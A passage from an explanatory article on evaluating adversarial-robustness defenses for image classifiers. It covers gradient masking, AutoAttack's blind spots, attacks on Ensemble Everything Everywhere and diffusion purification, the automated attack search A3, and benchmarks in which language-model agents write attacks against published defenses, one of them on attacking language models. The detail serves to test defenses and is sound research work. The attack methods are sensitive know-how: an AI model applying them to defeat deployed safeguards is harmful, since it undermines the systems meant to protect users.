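| Linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| Sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed line | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

The dashed line defense kept at least 60% accuracy under each of these attacks. But it never changes the predicted class, so the images that fooled the undefended network also fool the defended one, and its robust accuracy at this budget is at most 1.6%.

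Unlike Chen and colleagues' defense, the dashed line defense seems to satisfy all three of RobustBench's rules. It has no randomness or optimization loop, and its gradients aren't zero. They are the margin's original gradients multiplied by 0.7 or −0.3, so about half the time they point in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues attacked it only with versions of Square Attack, so their results don't show how well it would resist APGD or FAB-T. If those attacks failed too, the Square Attack warning wouldn't appear.

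### What surviving a black-box attack proves

Researchers sometimes treat a black-box attack's weak result as evidence that their gradients are sound, as Gonçalves and colleagues did for their network module. This inference assumes that the attack worked properly. Square Attack did not work properly on Chen and colleagues' defense, so the high accuracy under it was an error.

Comparing Square Attack with gradient-based attacks is informative mainly when Square Attack is more successful. If it is less successful, the gradients may be sound, or the defense may have weakened both kinds of attack. An evaluator can learn more by also running Square Attack on the network without the defense. If adding the defense raises accuracy under the attack from 0.09% to 80.59% without any retraining, the evaluator should be suspicious of the result.

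A broader version of the argument is that a defense is robust if it survives several attacks. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) make this argument for a malware classifier in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*. Their defense rounds the input features more coarsely when the model is uncertain, and it estimates uncertainty from ten randomized runs. Attacks succeeded 31% to 37% of the time, and the researchers took the consistent results as a sign of genuine robustness.

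But the five attacks in their test setup all follow gradients, so they can all fail for the same reason. Rounding and randomness are two of the best-known sources of misleading gradients. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi let gradients pass through the rounding step, as BPDA does, and say they tested adaptive attacks. Yet they also attribute the defense's strong result against one of the attacks to rounding disrupting the gradients, which is a reason to doubt that result.

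### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which seemed to make networks robust without adversarial training. The defense makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them all into one network. It then makes a separate prediction from each of several layers and combines these predictions with an operation called CrossMax.

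CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. For each class, it then outputs the third-highest score across the layers. If the adjusted scores for "dog" are 0, −0.4, −1.0, −1.3 and −2.0, the output is −1.0. Raising the fourth score from −1.3 to −1.1 has no effect, so its gradient is zero and provides no signal to a gradient-based attack, even though raising the score to −0.9 would change the output.

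Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its official code and attacked it at ε = 8/255. Their team included Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack. Each row below PGD adds something to the attack in the row above it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
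| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the additions to PGD, removing CrossMax lowered accuracy the most on both datasets, by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 points on CIFAR-100. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which lets gradients reach every layer. They then created adversarial examples for this easier-to-attack network and used them on the original.

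Combining this attack with a similar one based on APGD lowered accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack had therefore overstated robust accuracy by about 51 and 34 points, respectively. Each figure comes from only 100 images, but differences this large can't be due to sampling error. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version of AutoAttack they ran. If it was the one for randomized models, it didn't include Square Attack.

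They also checked the original evaluation by replacing the network's last layer with one built so that every test image had an adversarial example within the budget. A reliable attack should find one every time, but the original attack did so only 60% of the time. This check tests an attack without needing a second attack for comparison.

One argument for the defense was that attacks on it often produce changes that look like the target class to a person, as attacks on adversarially trained networks do. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some of their adversarial changes were recognizable, such as dog-like features added to a cat, but the defended network still had little robustness.

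Their own first report was also wrong. Their attack ran in several stages and measured changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the allowed size. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves its images, and a separate program checks them against the originals.

### Diffusion-based purification

Purification defenses try to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classifying it. The best-known ones use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The defense adds random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then removes the noise over many steps.

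According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack fails on these defenses because gradients vanish or explode over the many steps, computing them takes too much memory, and the results vary randomly. Many evaluators turned to BPDA, computing gradients as if the whole cleaning process left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works well for blurring or JPEG compression, where the output still closely resembles the input, but not for diffusion models, which make larger changes even to unattacked images.

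DiffPure, a purification defense from 2022, shows how long it can take to evaluate a defense correctly. Its developers ran AutoAttack using an approximation of the gradient of the full process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this approximation because its accuracy depends on a numerical solver, and tried a different one. Another team computed the full gradient, using more computation to save memory. According to *ADBM* (2024), both new evaluations were too weak because the first didn't use the full gradient and the second used too few steps or random draws.

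Much of the apparent robustness comes from the randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave an attacker advance knowledge of the random draws and found that the models had little ability to remove adversarial changes. A real attacker wouldn't know the draws but could submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose an image fools the defense on 10% of its random draws. A test that runs the defense once will count the image as robust 90% of the time, but an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of fooling the defense at least once.

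Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise this problem and another with averaged gradients in *DiffHammer*. Different draws can require different changes to the image, so the averaged direction may work well for none of them. Their attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove that a gradient-based attack on the full system effectively attacks the diffusion model, which is supposed to clean the image, and steers it toward outputs that the classifier gets wrong. They attribute the earlier, higher robustness estimates to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification per image. They report that the defense fails once both problems are corrected.

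Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that spreads smooth, low-frequency changes across the image, which diffusion models find hard to remove. *TARO* (2026) ran it against two purification defenses on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% robust accuracy for both. The attack isn't bound by the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so this result isn't comparable with RobustBench's figures. *TARO* also proposes a purification defense that did better in the same test, but DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for other researchers to attack it before trusting it.

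RobustBench excludes purification defenses of this kind because they are random. Its rule against optimization loops also excludes test-time defenses that update the network while classifying an image. One of these, DENT, takes more than seven times the normal computation, according to Chen and colleagues. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-evaluated test-time defenses in 2022 and broke nine of them, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

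### The case for adaptive attacks

In most of these cases, the attack that worked was designed for that specific defense. Zhang and colleagues, for example, knew that the defense used CrossMax, so they removed it. Tramèr and colleagues had already argued for such adaptive attacks in 2020, when they broke 13 defenses from three leading machine learning conferences.

The designers of all 13 defenses had tried adaptive attacks in their evaluations, so they knew that standard tests weren't enough, but their attacks were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that some of their own methods worked on several defenses, but none would have worked on all 13. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning.

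But most of the individual techniques are reusable. Zhang and colleagues broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere using only existing techniques, and argue that breaking a defense now rarely requires new research ideas. If so, software should be able to do at least part of the work of breaking one.

### Searching for an attack automatically

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called A3 that assembles an attack for each model. (A3 stands for Adaptive AutoAttack, but it is not the similarly named attack by Liu, Cheng and colleagues.) It works in two stages:

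1. It looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries removing individual components, or using BPDA on them, and measures how well APGD-CE then works.
2. It searches for a sequence of three attacks. For each place in the sequence, it tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images that the previous attacks missed. It keeps the best quarter, tests those on twice as many images, and repeats until one is left.

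The tool uses the modified network only to create images, and it counts an attack as successful only if the image also fools the original network. Its attacks cover every type in AutoAttack, including Square Attack.

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They extended AutoAttack with BPDA, so it wouldn't fail merely because a component had no gradient. Here are five of the results:

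| Model | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Wu and colleagues, adversarial training | 60.04% | 60.01% |
| The same model with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, with JPEG compression and altered scores | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Stutz and colleagues, with a detector for adversarial examples | 77.64% | 39.54% |

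Accuracy under A3 and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.08 points on the five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench. On ten of the full set of 24 models, A3 lowered accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did.

The model with altered scores closely resembles the defenses by Chen and Fu. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 5.15% when the network lacked the two additions. The additions made it look 10 points more robust, but A3 eliminated almost all of this apparent gain, mainly by removing the step that altered the scores.

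The detector had the largest error. A3 reduced its accuracy to 26.87% using a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. This was below the 31.6% that Stutz and colleagues had reached with attacks designed for their own defense.

A3 can still greatly overestimate robustness if it has too little time. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network at ε = 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and A3's normal search left 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%. That search took almost 26 hours, and running the attack it found took another 38. A3 is also limited to combining techniques that people have already added to its collection, so researchers still have to invent new ones.

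### Attacks written by language models

Language models can, in principle, write an attack after reading a defense's code. Carlini and colleagues tested this on 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified defenses from a course that teaches people to attack them. An agent (a language model that can write and run code) had to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. The researchers counted a defense as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

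In the version presented at a conference in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defenses but only 37% of the real ones. The best single model they mention, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke nearly as many of the simplified defenses as Opus 4 (75% compared with 79%), but only 13% of the real ones.

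An earlier version of the paper breaks the work into steps. For the 51 real defenses, Carlini and colleagues report how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got:

| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Use the gradient in a one-step attack | 13 |
| Turn this into a working PGD attack | 11 |

Many failures came from ordinary programming problems. No model in that version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the library didn't have. Other failures involved gradients. In one case, the agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which is unrelated to the loss. When a defense's gradients were misleading, the agents never correctly identified a fix.

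Attacking a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, far less than a researcher's time. The results are for 2025 models, and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the 37% is probably out of date. Many of the defenses have published breaks that a model could have seen in training, although giving the agents the papers describing those breaks didn't help them much at the time. Gradient-free attacks alone can break some defenses, which would let an agent succeed without understanding the defense.

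Agents can also invent better general-purpose attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that they improved on more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models, and argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum test for a new defense.

### The case for a fixed test

Adaptive attacks can take a lot of work. Even an automated search took 64 hours for one k-WTA network, more than four times as long as AutoAttack took on any model that Croce and colleagues timed. For the leading adversarially trained models, Yao and colleagues spent 9 to 13 hours on each search and found attacks that ran faster than AutoAttack but lowered accuracy almost no further.

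The result also depends on who runs the attack. The designers of the 13 defenses had tried adaptive attacks and failed to break them, but Tramèr and colleagues succeeded. An attack may therefore fail because it was poorly designed rather than because the model is robust. Designers have little incentive to break their own work, and a custom attack gives them many choices that readers can't easily check. Attackers can also mistakenly report success, as the oversized changes in Zhang and colleagues' first report showed.

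Comparing models also becomes difficult. Suppose a team of experts spends a month attacking model A and lowers its robust accuracy to 58%, while model B's own designers spend an afternoon attacking B and get 60%. B may lead only because the attack on it was weaker. AutoAttack uses the same settings for both models and gives nearly the same result every time, so the effort is equal. But if B's defense happens to weaken AutoAttack, AutoAttack can still rank the two models in the wrong order.

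Evaluators can run AutoAttack on every model and save adaptive attacks for models with unusual components, where Yao and colleagues found the largest errors. If an adaptive attack succeeds, its designers can publish the altered images, and anyone whose hardware classifies 1,000 images a second can check 10,000 of them in ten seconds. Checking randomized defenses takes more care, because the same image may fool the model on one run but not the next.
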